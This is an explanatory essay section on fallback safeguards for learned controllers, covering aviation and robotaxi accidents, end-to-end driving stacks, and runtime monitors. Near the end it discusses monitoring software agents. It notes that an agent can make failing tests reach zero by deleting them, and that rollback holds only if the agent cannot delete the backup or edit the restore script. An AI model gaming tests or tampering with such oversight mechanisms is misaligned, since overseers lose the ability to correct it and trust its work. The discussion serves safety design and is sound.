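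The software can recover the aircraft without identifying what is wrong with the pilot, who may have failed silently by losing consciousness or actively by becoming disoriented and steering toward the ground. Lockheed Martin describes a student who fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre and woke while the aircraft was already recovering. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* describes how a version of the system also saved a disoriented F-22 pilot over Alaska in June 2020.

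Published totals of aircraft saved differ mainly because they come from different dates. In May 2020, Lockheed Martin counted 9 F-16s and 10 pilots, according to Defence Blog. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, later gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Its undated web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The latest official count is 12 F-16s saved since 2014, from *1 Sec to Live* (2025), a notice by the US aviation regulator's FAA Safety Team for a talk that July. Lockheed Martin's current page also gives 12 aircraft, with 13 pilots. The extra pilot is presumably the second person in a two-seater. EurAsian Times adds three F-22s, for a total of 15 aircraft.

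The Air Force was still upgrading the F-16 system in May 2026 (Air Education and Training Command, 2026). Aviation Week reports that the Navy will fit the system to two more types of aircraft.

A simple automatic fallback on more than 600 F-16s has saved about one aircraft a year over a decade of routine flying. This is good evidence that such a fallback can save lives, but much weaker evidence about fallbacks for learned controllers. The F-16 system rarely has to step in because trained pilots rarely fly at the ground, and a learned controller could need rescuing far more often.

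The hazard is also unusually narrow. The terrain is fixed and mapped, and climbing is nearly always safe, so one manoeuvre covers almost every case. A car has no equivalent, because both braking and swerving can cause a collision. The recovery is also designed for an undamaged aircraft and lasts only seconds, after which someone has to resume flying.

### Lost airspeed over the Atlantic

Air France Flight 447 is a well-documented case of control passing from automation to people, though it involved no learned component. On 1 June 2009 the aircraft, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigators, the BEA, published their findings in *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

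An A330's computers normally stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft, or raising the nose so far that the wings lose much of their lift. This protection needs consistent air data. As Air France 447 crossed the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings stopped agreeing. According to the BEA, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), this disconnected the autopilot and put the flight controls into alternate law, a mode with fewer protections. The captain had left the cockpit shortly before, so the two copilots were the fallback and had to fly by hand.

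AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* explains that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. They raised the nose and stalled the aircraft less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but they did not recover. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft went from cruising at 35,000 feet to the sea in four and a half minutes.

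The trigger worked. Without a reliable airspeed reading, the software arguably shouldn't have kept flying as if it had one, and it handed over control while the aircraft was in steady flight. By the definition used for Simplex, the aircraft was then in the recoverable region for a trained crew but not for this crew, and nobody had checked for that difference. AVweb notes that the pilots' training met the regulatory standards.

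The ice was also a common-cause failure, because it disabled the autopilot and the stall protection and removed part of the information the pilots needed to do those jobs themselves. Fitting several probes doesn't help much if they share a design and fly through the same cloud. Airbus and Air France already knew of shortcomings in these probes, and work to replace them had begun two days before the crash.

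Without an airspeed reading, a pilot can set the nose angle and engine power to values known to suit the aircraft's weight and height, and wait. This fallback is feedforward control, because the pilot takes the settings from a table instead of correcting a measured speed. The safe response to the failed measurement was therefore to rely on a simple prediction, which the crew had not practised doing.

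### Emergency braking switched off

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

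The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or "other". *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that each change reset the tracking. The software therefore never detected that she was moving into the car's path. 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to swerve around what it treated as a stationary object. It recognised the emergency only at 1.2 seconds, with the car travelling at 40 miles per hour.

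This was an active failure, in which the predictor kept supplying wrong forecasts. Two automatic fallbacks might have contained it, but Uber had disabled both. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking because it was incompatible with the driving system. Uber's developers had also disabled the driving system's own emergency braking and steering, which were known to behave erratically. The car therefore began to slow gently and alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact.

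By a rough calculation, full braking with 1.2 seconds left would have reduced the impact speed from 40 miles per hour to about 18. The woman was then about 21 metres away, and a car travelling at 40 miles per hour (17.9 metres per second) needs 27 metres to stop if it decelerates at 6 m/s², as in the earlier example. Braking 0.3 seconds sooner would have prevented the collision, if we ignore the time brakes take to reach full force.

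A simple brake also works without classifying an object as a pedestrian or a vehicle. The geometric obstacle detector in the designs by Bansal and colleagues is meant for this kind of failure, because it checks only whether something tall enough is in the way. Uber did have real reasons for disabling the brakes, since two systems that both command the brakes can conflict, and needless hard stops can cause rear-end collisions. Its mistake was to remove the floor before it had a replacement of similar reliability.

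The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was watching a video on a phone. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, while its competitor Cruise used two. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's test programme lacked a formal safety plan and dedicated safety staff.

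An attentive driver might well have braked in time, since the road was lit and the woman was crossing several lanes. But people monitor poorly when they have nothing to do for most of a shift, and an alert 0.2 seconds before impact leaves no time to take over. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

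### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

In the Cruise accident, the fallback did act, and it caused further injury. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over out of traffic. It moved off again and dragged the woman underneath it about 20 feet (6 metres).

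The following month, Cruise filed a recall notice with federal regulators for the software in 950 vehicles. The company said in the notice that the car should have stayed still after a collision like this one.

Pulling over is about the worst response when a person is under the car, though it is sensible after a scrape on a busy road, where a stationary car may cause a second crash. Whether the manoeuvre is safe depends on what happened in the collision, which the software got wrong here. A fallback that needs a correct diagnosis isn't independent of the part that makes the diagnosis, however simple the manoeuvre. A Simplex proof would cover this accident only if its state variables included whether a person was under the car.

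A safer default is for the car to stop and let a person check the scene before it moves again. A Waymo robotaxi did this in Santa Monica in 2026 after it hit a child. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour before it braked, and it stopped in its lane almost immediately after the collision. A remote agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

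One car waiting in a traffic lane after a collision does little harm, but the harm grows when many cars wait at once and the people they are waiting for can't keep up.

### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car first sends a request to a remote assistant and waits for confirmation that it is safe to go. The assistant gives advice but does not take over the driving, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

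This worked for the first few hours. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above the usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park its cars or call them back to depots.

Waymo (2026) gave figures for the outage to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi rides. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The San Francisco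 County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) later wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

The fallback was overloaded because every car met the same problem on the same evening. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Suppose that all 70 are available to 600 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, so that together they can give 140 answers a minute. (Apart from the 70, these numbers are invented.)

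| How often each car needs an answer | Cars driving | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|
| After every 10 minutes of driving | 571 | 29 |
| After every 2 minutes of driving | 280 | 320 |

When the cars need answers five times as often, eleven times as many are stationary. In the second row, the assistants are working as fast as they can and the average wait in the queue is still under two minutes, yet more than half of the fleet is stopped in the road. Stationary cars that block other robotaxis make the problem worse, as Smith, a law scholar, noticed in pictures from that evening. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* also suggests that sorting the requests poorly could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

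Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That distinction helps in deciding who should fix what, but for safety purposes the remote assistants are part of the system, and the cars' software relied on them to answer quickly. Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, when a surge on this scale could not have happened.

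The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well. It lists 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The fire department recorded three cases that affected its work:

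- At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car out of the way of other crews.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a unit on its way to a fire that crews had been sent to at 5:32 p.m. Twenty-one minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold with the company.

That dispatcher was calling Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, which was the backup for a car that would not move. City dispatchers made 31 calls, lasting more than two and a half hours in total, and one person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The two safeguards were not fully independent, because the blackout that stopped the cars also overloaded the hotline. Waymo's own facilities were losing power too, so it had begun sending cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m.

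Problems continued for some time after the service was suspended, with most reports reaching the city between 6 and 8 p.m. The empty cars still had to drive to a depot or parking space, and they met more dark signals on the way.

The suspension might have helped more if it had come earlier, so Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. These changes reduce the load on the fallback by letting the cars decide more for themselves. That seems reasonable after 7,000 crossings, but it makes safety depend more on the driving software and less on the person checking it.

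Smith points out that if the power cut had also brought down the wireless networks, no assistant could have answered, however many were on duty. Pausing in a live traffic lane is a weak fallback for a car in that position, and Smith has long argued that it should not count as a "minimal risk condition", the standard term for a safe end to a trip.

### Wrong answers and mass stoppages in 2026

A quick answer from a remote assistant can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped, as the law requires, before any other vehicle did. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent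 answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without injuring anyone.

The car was already in a safe state when it sent the question, so the fallback made things worse. One remedy would be to let an assistant's answer add caution but never remove it. But in a blackout, that rule would leave cars stuck at dark signals, where the assistant's job is to say that it is safe to go. A person at the scene might not have done better, since five human drivers also passed the stopped bus.

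This was one of a series. School Bus Fleet reports at least 19 violations around school buses in Austin, and Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December 2025 to correct the problem. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that federal regulators were investigating in November 2026 whether that fix had worked.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, a fault stopped robotaxis across the city of Wuhan, China. The cars were run by Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu. Caixin Global (2026) reports that police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

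The police reported no injuries, but the cars had not reached a safe state. Some had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The Republic reports that passengers were afraid to get out. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

The police did not say which part of the system failed. If a central service was at fault, the cars needed to be able to leave the traffic lanes without it. If the fault was in software on every car, the system for leaving the lanes needed to be separate from the faulty part. Either way, the fault affected about 100 cars on one evening, so a risk estimate that treats each car's failures as independent would have been badly wrong.

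A stationary car also uses energy. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic, and some ran out of battery and had to be towed (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Waiting is a fallback that depends on the battery, like the return trip of the rover described by Phan and colleagues. It is safe only for a limited time, and a car in a traffic jam may be unable to reach a charger before that time is up.

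The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links such failures to Waymo's expansion to 15 US cities, where the cars keep encountering situations that nobody prepared them for. A larger fleet also puts more load on a shared fallback.

San Francisco has asked the state to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans scaled to the size of their fleets and test those plans in exercises with local agencies. State rules with a 1 July deadline already require a dedicated emergency telephone line and a two-way voice link in each car, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. At a city hearing in March 2026, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 30-second response required by a new state law with the wait of about 50 minutes during the blackout.

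In May 2026 state officials asked Waymo how it would protect riders and the public in a major disruption, and Waymo described its response teams, mitigations and messages to riders. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state that August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, as in the blackout. Commission staff ruled that the objection was outside their review because another state agency decides whether the cars are safe on public roads.

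### Comparing the causes

| Case | What was left to act | What called on it | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Two copilots flying by hand | Conflicting airspeed readings | No training for this failure, and the same data missing |
| Uber, Tempe | The operator | A warning 0.2 s before impact | Automatic braking disabled; operator watching a video |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Pulling over after a collision | A collision | Software had misclassified the impact |
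| Waymo, San Francisco blackout | Waiting for a remote assistant | Dark traffic signals | Too many requests at once |
| Waymo, Austin | Waiting for a remote assistant | A stopped school bus | Wrong answer |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan | Stopping in the road | A suspected system failure | Stopping place was itself dangerous |

Each cause calls for a different remedy. Uber needed a check before every drive that some emergency brake would be active whenever the learned system was. Cruise's pullover worked mechanically but was based on a wrong diagnosis of the collision, so a better brake would not have helped. It needed a default that stays safe under every plausible diagnosis, or a separate source of information. After the blackout, Waymo needed more capacity to answer requests, or fewer requests. In Austin, the answer came in time, so more assistants would have made no difference.

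Air France 447 and Tempe both ended with a handover to people who were not ready, but the time they had to respond was very different. The Air France copilots had most of a minute before the aircraft stalled, which is long enough for a trained response, so training could have fixed that handover. Uber's operator in Tempe had only 0.2 seconds after the alert, which is too short for any response, so the car needed an automatic brake or an operator who was already watching the road.

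Several of these accidents broke an assumption stated in the proofs for switching designs. For example, the proofs assume that the monitor has the correct state, and in the Cruise case it did not. The blackout is harder to fit to those proofs, because a Simplex proof covers one machine with its own fallback, while hundreds of Waymo's cars shared a fallback of about 70 people. When cars share a fallback, each car's recoverable region depends on how many others need help at that moment, which no sensor on the car measures.

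People were part of the fallback in most of these cases. Unlike a fixed controller, they can handle situations that no designer anticipated. Firefighters moved cars by hand during the blackout, and most stopped cars drove on once an assistant answered. But a person's performance varies with training, attention and workload, and the designer cannot prove a bound on it in advance.

### Counting saves and crashes

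None of these records gives a failure rate. Investigators write reports about accidents, so the cases in the table are there because the fallback fell short. Aircraft had lost their airspeed readings to ice before Flight 447, and according to AVweb, European regulators had analysed those events. The earlier crews landed safely, and few people have heard of them. Judging pilots as a fallback from the Flight 447 crash alone would make them seem far worse than they are.

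The Auto GCAS total has the opposite bias, because it counts only successes. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of the ground collisions that kill F-16 pilots, but we cannot confirm that figure from 12 saves. We would need to know how many crashes the system failed to prevent to check the figure, and how often it pulled up unnecessarily to judge its drawbacks.

The blackout figures come closest to giving a rate, but they set only a loose upper limit. If all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than 23 for every 100 signals crossed. The true number is lower because some stops had nothing to do with signals, but nobody outside Waymo can say by how much. A Waymo representative told the March hearing that the company's cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers. That figure covers the whole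 system on all its trips, most of which probably need no fallback, so it could be excellent even if the fallback were poor. Judging the fallback requires knowing how often the cars request help and how long they wait for it. According to the SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or how many remote operators the company has for each car.

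## Systems in which one learned model both predicts and acts

If the drone controller loses its wind forecast, two feedback terms remain and the drone still holds its position loosely. Many newer machines would have nothing comparable left. End-to-end driving networks and vision-language-action models turn camera images into a car's path or a robot's movements. A language-model agent, which is a language model that can run commands on a computer, writes its plans and its commands with the same network. The controller in each case is

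u = f(observations, instructions)

where f is one large learned function. An engineer can't set the forecast to zero and see what the rest does, because no separate term holds the forecast. Deleting the model deletes the controller.

When the learned model fails, some lower-level control usually still works. A robot arm's joints, for example, have their own feedback controllers, which can hold the arm still if the network stops sending movements. Holding still is a good feedback floor when the arm is above an empty table, but if the arm is holding a pan of wax over a hotplate, the wax could overheat.

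A better feedback floor is hard to build when prediction and action share weights, when the fallback needs learned perception to locate obstacles, or when the task has no measured error for a feedback controller to reduce.

### Prediction and action in the same weights

World action models are robot models that use one network to forecast the next moments of video and select movements. Skipping the forecast at run time comes close to removing the predictor. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 50 simulated two-armed tasks. The robot succeeded in 91.8% of trials without a forecast, compared with 90.6% and 91.3% for two versions that generated one. A version that had never learned to predict video succeeded in 83.8%. Most of the benefit of video prediction therefore seemed to come from training, where learning to predict had shaped the weights that produce the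 movements.

In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that this holds only in familiar conditions. They compared two versions with the same architecture and training budget, but let only one use the forecast when choosing movements.

| Test (simulated) | Success with forecast | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% |
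| Only 10 demonstrations per task in training | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, seen only on video | 69.9% | 5.9% |

Losing the forecast does little harm to performance until the surroundings change, which is when a feedback floor is most likely to matter. Zhou and colleagues also found that the network didn't need a finished forecast. One pass over pure noise, in the slots reserved for future frames, recovered almost all of the lost performance. The useful part of the prediction is therefore an intermediate computation that no one can identify as a separate predictor.

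Each version in these comparisons was tested the way it had been trained to run. A robot that lost its forecast in service would still be using weights trained to rely on one, so it would probably do worse than a version trained to run without it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also describes the real-world evidence for the *Fast-WAM* result as limited. A learned model still controlled every movement, so none of these success rates measures the performance of a feedback floor.

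### Hand-written planners on learned perception

Some driving networks are easier to separate into a predictor and a planner. UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023, produces detected objects, forecasts of their motion and a map of the drivable area before its last learned module plans a path. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), the engineer Andreas Look replaced that module with sixteen textbook planners in turn and kept the rest of the network frozen. The tests used 436 scenarios in a simulator that renders camera images from recordings of real drives. Nine of the textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own, and the best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner did so in 13.

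A hand-written planner can replace a learned one, at least for this model. It is less clear whether it could take over when the learned one fails. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The best textbook planner avoided hitting a car in 51 of those and finished the route in 31, but it hit a car in the other 131. Look doesn't establish how many of the 131 were due to the shared perception, because both planners may have been at fault. The planners clearly shared one weakness, which is that UniAD's forecasts don't anticipate another car steering toward the vehicle. In those scenarios the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's. The textbook planner also drove each route from the start, whereas a fallback would take over with a crash perhaps seconds away.

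*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety filter to a learned planner that still drives the car. The filter's five rules limit the throttle, brake and steering to prevent collisions, speeding, running red lights, endangering pedestrians and cornering too fast. In tests of unusual situations, the filter raised the success rate by 15% and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%.

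The rules contain no learning, but their information about the scene comes from the same network pass that produces the command. If the network misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian rule may never apply. One channel depends less on the network, since it uses radar returns to brake for any solid object, including debris the network can't classify. But it ignores objects away from the network's planned path, so an error in that path can exclude a real obstacle from the check. The lidar detector in Perception Simplex, described earlier, avoids this dependence.

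### Tasks with no error to measure

A feedback controller needs a measured error and an action known to reduce it. A car that has located its lane can measure its distance from the centre and steer back. There is no such error to measure when crossing a busy junction or folding a towel, which Yuan and colleagues used as a real-world test.

An agent repairing a program can count failing tests, but a simple rule can't use that count to choose which line to change. The count can also reach zero because the agent has deleted the tests. A fallback for tasks like these usually has to have a simpler goal, such as stopping, holding still or undoing what the learned model did.

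### NVIDIA's second stack

The main engineering solution for cars is a second complete software stack, covering every step from sensor data to driving commands. NVIDIA describes its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end model "for core driving" beside a "parallel classical safety stack". According to the product page, the safety stack does its own perception as well as planning, unlike the planners Look tested. Mercedes-Benz uses this system in Western markets and software from another company, Momenta, in China.

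Sources differ on how the car arbitrates between the two stacks. In a diagram from NVIDIA (2025), the car's controller receives either a "validated E2E plan" or a "fallback plan", which is a Simplex switch. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). Tech Defused reports that this evaluator determines which stack is active at any moment. The technology writer Ksenia Se, who rode in the car with an NVIDIA executive, describes something closer to a filter. In her account, the end-to-end model might detect a gap and propose a right turn at a red light, and the classical stack blocks the turn where the rules forbid it.

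These descriptions are compatible, since one system can both veto commands and supply a plan, but the two functions need different safety arguments. If the system vetoes a right turn, the car can usually wait, but a veto halfway across a junction is safe only if the second stack can supply a plan for getting the car out of it.

Both stacks depend on the car's sensors, which Se lists as cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors feeding a central computer, with no mention of lidar. Low sun in the front camera could therefore impair both stacks at once. The "classical" stack probably uses learned components too, because reading road signs from camera images normally takes a trained network. NVIDIA doesn't say in its descriptions of the design whether the two stacks share training data.

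The CLA is a Level 2 car, so the driver must supervise and remains the final fallback. A planned robotaxi version of the Mercedes S-Class would have no driver. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, says the robotaxi will add redundant computers and lidar and run both stacks in parallel.

There is little independent evidence about results. The European crash-test programme Euro NCAP named the CLA its best performer of 2025, but that award covers crash protection and driver assistance, not how the car arbitrates between two driving stacks. The rest is mainly accounts of demonstration rides. Dickmann (2026), an engineering consultant, found the driving strikingly natural during an hour in and around Sindelfingen. Se was also impressed, but noticed some hesitation and needless braking. An hour without a dangerous failure is compatible with a true rate of up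 to three an hour, so rides like these can't show how well the second stack works.

NVIDIA's descriptions also give no figures for how often the stacks disagree, how often each one prevails, or how often the rejected plan was better.

### How often two planners disagree

In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) published such figures for a research system that ran a rule-based planner and a largely learned one side by side in 1,118 simulated scenarios. At each step, a verifier rejected any plan that it predicted would cause a collision within two seconds. A scoring rule then chose between the remaining plans. If none remained, the car braked hard.

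The two plans scored equally in 52.6% of steps. The rule-based plan scored higher in 28.8% and the learned one in 18.6%. Outright rejections were much rarer:

| Outcome of verification | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| Rule-based plan rejected | 0.45% |
| Learned plan rejected | 0.37% |
| At least one rejected | 0.70% |
| Both rejected | 0.12% |

If the rejections were independent, both plans would have been rejected together in about 3 of the 166,806 steps. Both were rejected in 197, so a safety calculation that multiplied the two rejection rates would have underestimated joint rejections by a factor of about 70. Some situations are hard for any planner, and both plans were checked against the same simple forecast of other cars' motion.

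Adding the second planner did not reduce collisions. Each original planner caused 25 at-fault collisions. With the new verifier and stronger emergency brake, the rule-based planner alone caused 17, the learned one alone 15, and the two together 16. Using both did improve the driving and cut the number of scenarios that scored zero to 17, from 28 and 23. However, the combination did worse than the better single planner in 4 of 14 scenario types because it occasionally switched to the weaker plan. The simulation gave both planners the positions of other vehicles, so they did not have to find them in camera images.

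### The case for a single network

Advocates of end-to-end driving argue that a hand-written stack drives worse than a learned model. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), said that Tesla had tried the modular approach and found that "codifying human values is really difficult". One example is a large puddle on a two-way road. Driving around it means entering the oncoming lane, which a rule would normally forbid, but the lane is visibly clear. A programmer would have to weigh driving through the puddle against the risk of entering the oncoming lane for every such case.

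Elluswamy also argues that the interface between perception and planning "can be very lossy", and that a single network runs in a predictable time, unlike branching code. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy granted that modular systems are easier to debug but said that "the overall ceiling is quite low". Alex Kendall of Wayve, which also builds end-to-end systems, told Fortune (2025) that "none of this is hand-programmed", referring to the car's speed and lane choices.

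In the best example from the Tesla talks, a car ahead lost control on a motorway, hit a barrier and bounced back. The Tesla was already braking at about 4 m/s² while the other car was still sliding away from the Tesla's path. At that moment, a constant-velocity forecast like the one in *Mosaic* would have predicted no collision.

Test results conflict. In *ROSE-Drive* (2026), a rule-based planner scored 73.8 and 47.7 on two measures, while a version in which the learned model did more of the driving scored 97.2 and 90.9. Look found the opposite with UniAD. That result may not hold for better networks, because a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than all sixteen of Look's planners. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, say that early operational evidence suggests end-to-end learning copes with rare situations, though the products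 that several manufacturers plan to sell from 2026 still need a supervising driver.

Elluswamy says that driving with Tesla's system is twice as safe as driving manually with active safety features, over more than 10 billion miles. Most of those cars have a driver who can intervene, so the figure reflects the network and the driver together. Waymo tried the same tools, but its executive Thirumalai said that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

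Much of Tesla's argument concerns everyday driving, which a fallback doesn't have to do well. It can handle puddles badly as long as it can bring the car to a safe stop. The argument is stronger against a second stack that can veto the learned plan, because that stack has to judge the plan correctly every time. For example, a rule against entering the oncoming lane would block a sensible detour around a puddle.

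Arbitration can also add faults. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the learned stack produces a dangerous plan in 100 of every million decisions. The arbiter catches 90% of these but also rejects one good plan in 1,000, and the fallback plan is dangerous one time in 50. Each million decisions then produces 10 dangerous outcomes that the arbiter misses, about 2 in which the fallback fails after a correct rejection, and 20 caused by needless switches. The total of 32 is about a third of the original risk. If the arbiter instead rejects one good plan in 200, needless switches cause 100 dangerous outcomes and the total rises to 112, which is worse than having no second stack. Whether NVIDIA's design is safer than a single network therefore depends on disagreement figures that its descriptions omit.

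Tesla uses a different kind of redundancy, with two chips in each car that hold copies of the same networks. Elluswamy says that one chip can drive the car if the other fails. This protects against a broken chip or power supply but gives little protection against a wrong decision, because identical networks with the same inputs should make the same mistake. Tesla's network can also output detected objects and explanations of its choices, which helps engineers find faults, but these outputs come from the same network that may be at fault.

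| Design | What acts when the learned driver is wrong | What it shares with the learned driver |
|---|---|---|
| Look's planners on UniAD, if used as a fallback | Hand-written planner | Perception and forecasts |
| Filter of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues | Rules that limit the command | Most perception, and the planned path |
| NVIDIA in the CLA | Classical stack, then the driver | Sensors and central computer |
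| Tesla | Second chip, and a driver in supervised cars | The networks themselves |

### Safe commands that lose the mission

A fallback can keep a car from hitting anything and still leave it unable to do its job. Suppose an electric van with 50 km of range has to collect a parcel 10 km east of its starting point and deliver it 20 km west of that point. The trip takes 40 km, but if a faulty planner sends the van west first, each kilometre in the wrong direction adds two to the trip. Once the van has gone more than 5 km west, it can no longer finish, even though it has driven safely.

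In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a faulty planner that skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted the fuel budget. It completed 44% of its missions both with no monitor and with a Simplex monitor, which checked only driving safety and detected none of the mission faults. Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or the mission impossible. This raised the success rate to 73%. In a smaller test with a learned controller choosing the commands, the success rate rose from 28% to 75%.

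Predicting four steps ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 52% to 72%. In effect, the monitor adds the checkpoints and the remaining fuel to the state, much as Maderbacher and colleagues added a clock for their water tanks.

Recovery was the weaker part because the fallback only slows down and follows its lane, which can't make up for a missed checkpoint. The fallback had taken over in all 30 missions that still failed, and 24 of those also involved a driving-safety failure. A better fallback would have to replan the route, which would make it more complex and harder to verify. For a parcel van, accepting a failed delivery may be better than adding that complexity, but a drone that can't reach a landing site before its battery runs out will crash.

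### Undoing an agent's work

A software agent that only reads files can stop safely at any time, but stopping is riskier for an agent that changes things. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new database, copying each record and then deleting the original. If a monitor halts it after 4,000 accounts, a website that still reads the old database can't find those accounts. Finishing the job might be safer than stopping, but it would require relying on the agent that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable.

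Rollback is often a better fallback. Before the agent starts, an engineer saves a copy of the database and tests a short script that restores it. The script doesn't depend on what the agent was trying to do. The Simplex proof applies almost unchanged if the recoverable region is defined as the set of states from which the script can still restore a working system.

This works only if the agent can't delete the saved copy or edit the script. The monitor must also leave enough time for the script to run. If the work has to end within an hour and restoring takes 20 minutes, the monitor must intervene by minute 40, even if every later command looks harmless by itself. Restoring an old copy also erases whatever other people have done since, such as placing orders.

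Some actions leave the recoverable region at once. Nobody can make a published password secret again, and a payment may be hard to get back. The designer can hold such actions until the end, but something other than the agent still has to check them before they run.

A validated solver can do this where the consequences follow known physics. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system of software agents that their company, MSBAI, built for engineering and space operations. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks the consequential ones against hard limits, and a validated physics program makes the final decision. They contrast this with language-model agents that judge their own work or pass it to a second model that may have the same blind spots. In their view, control requires "a check that can refuse an action", which a prompt to be careful does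 not provide.

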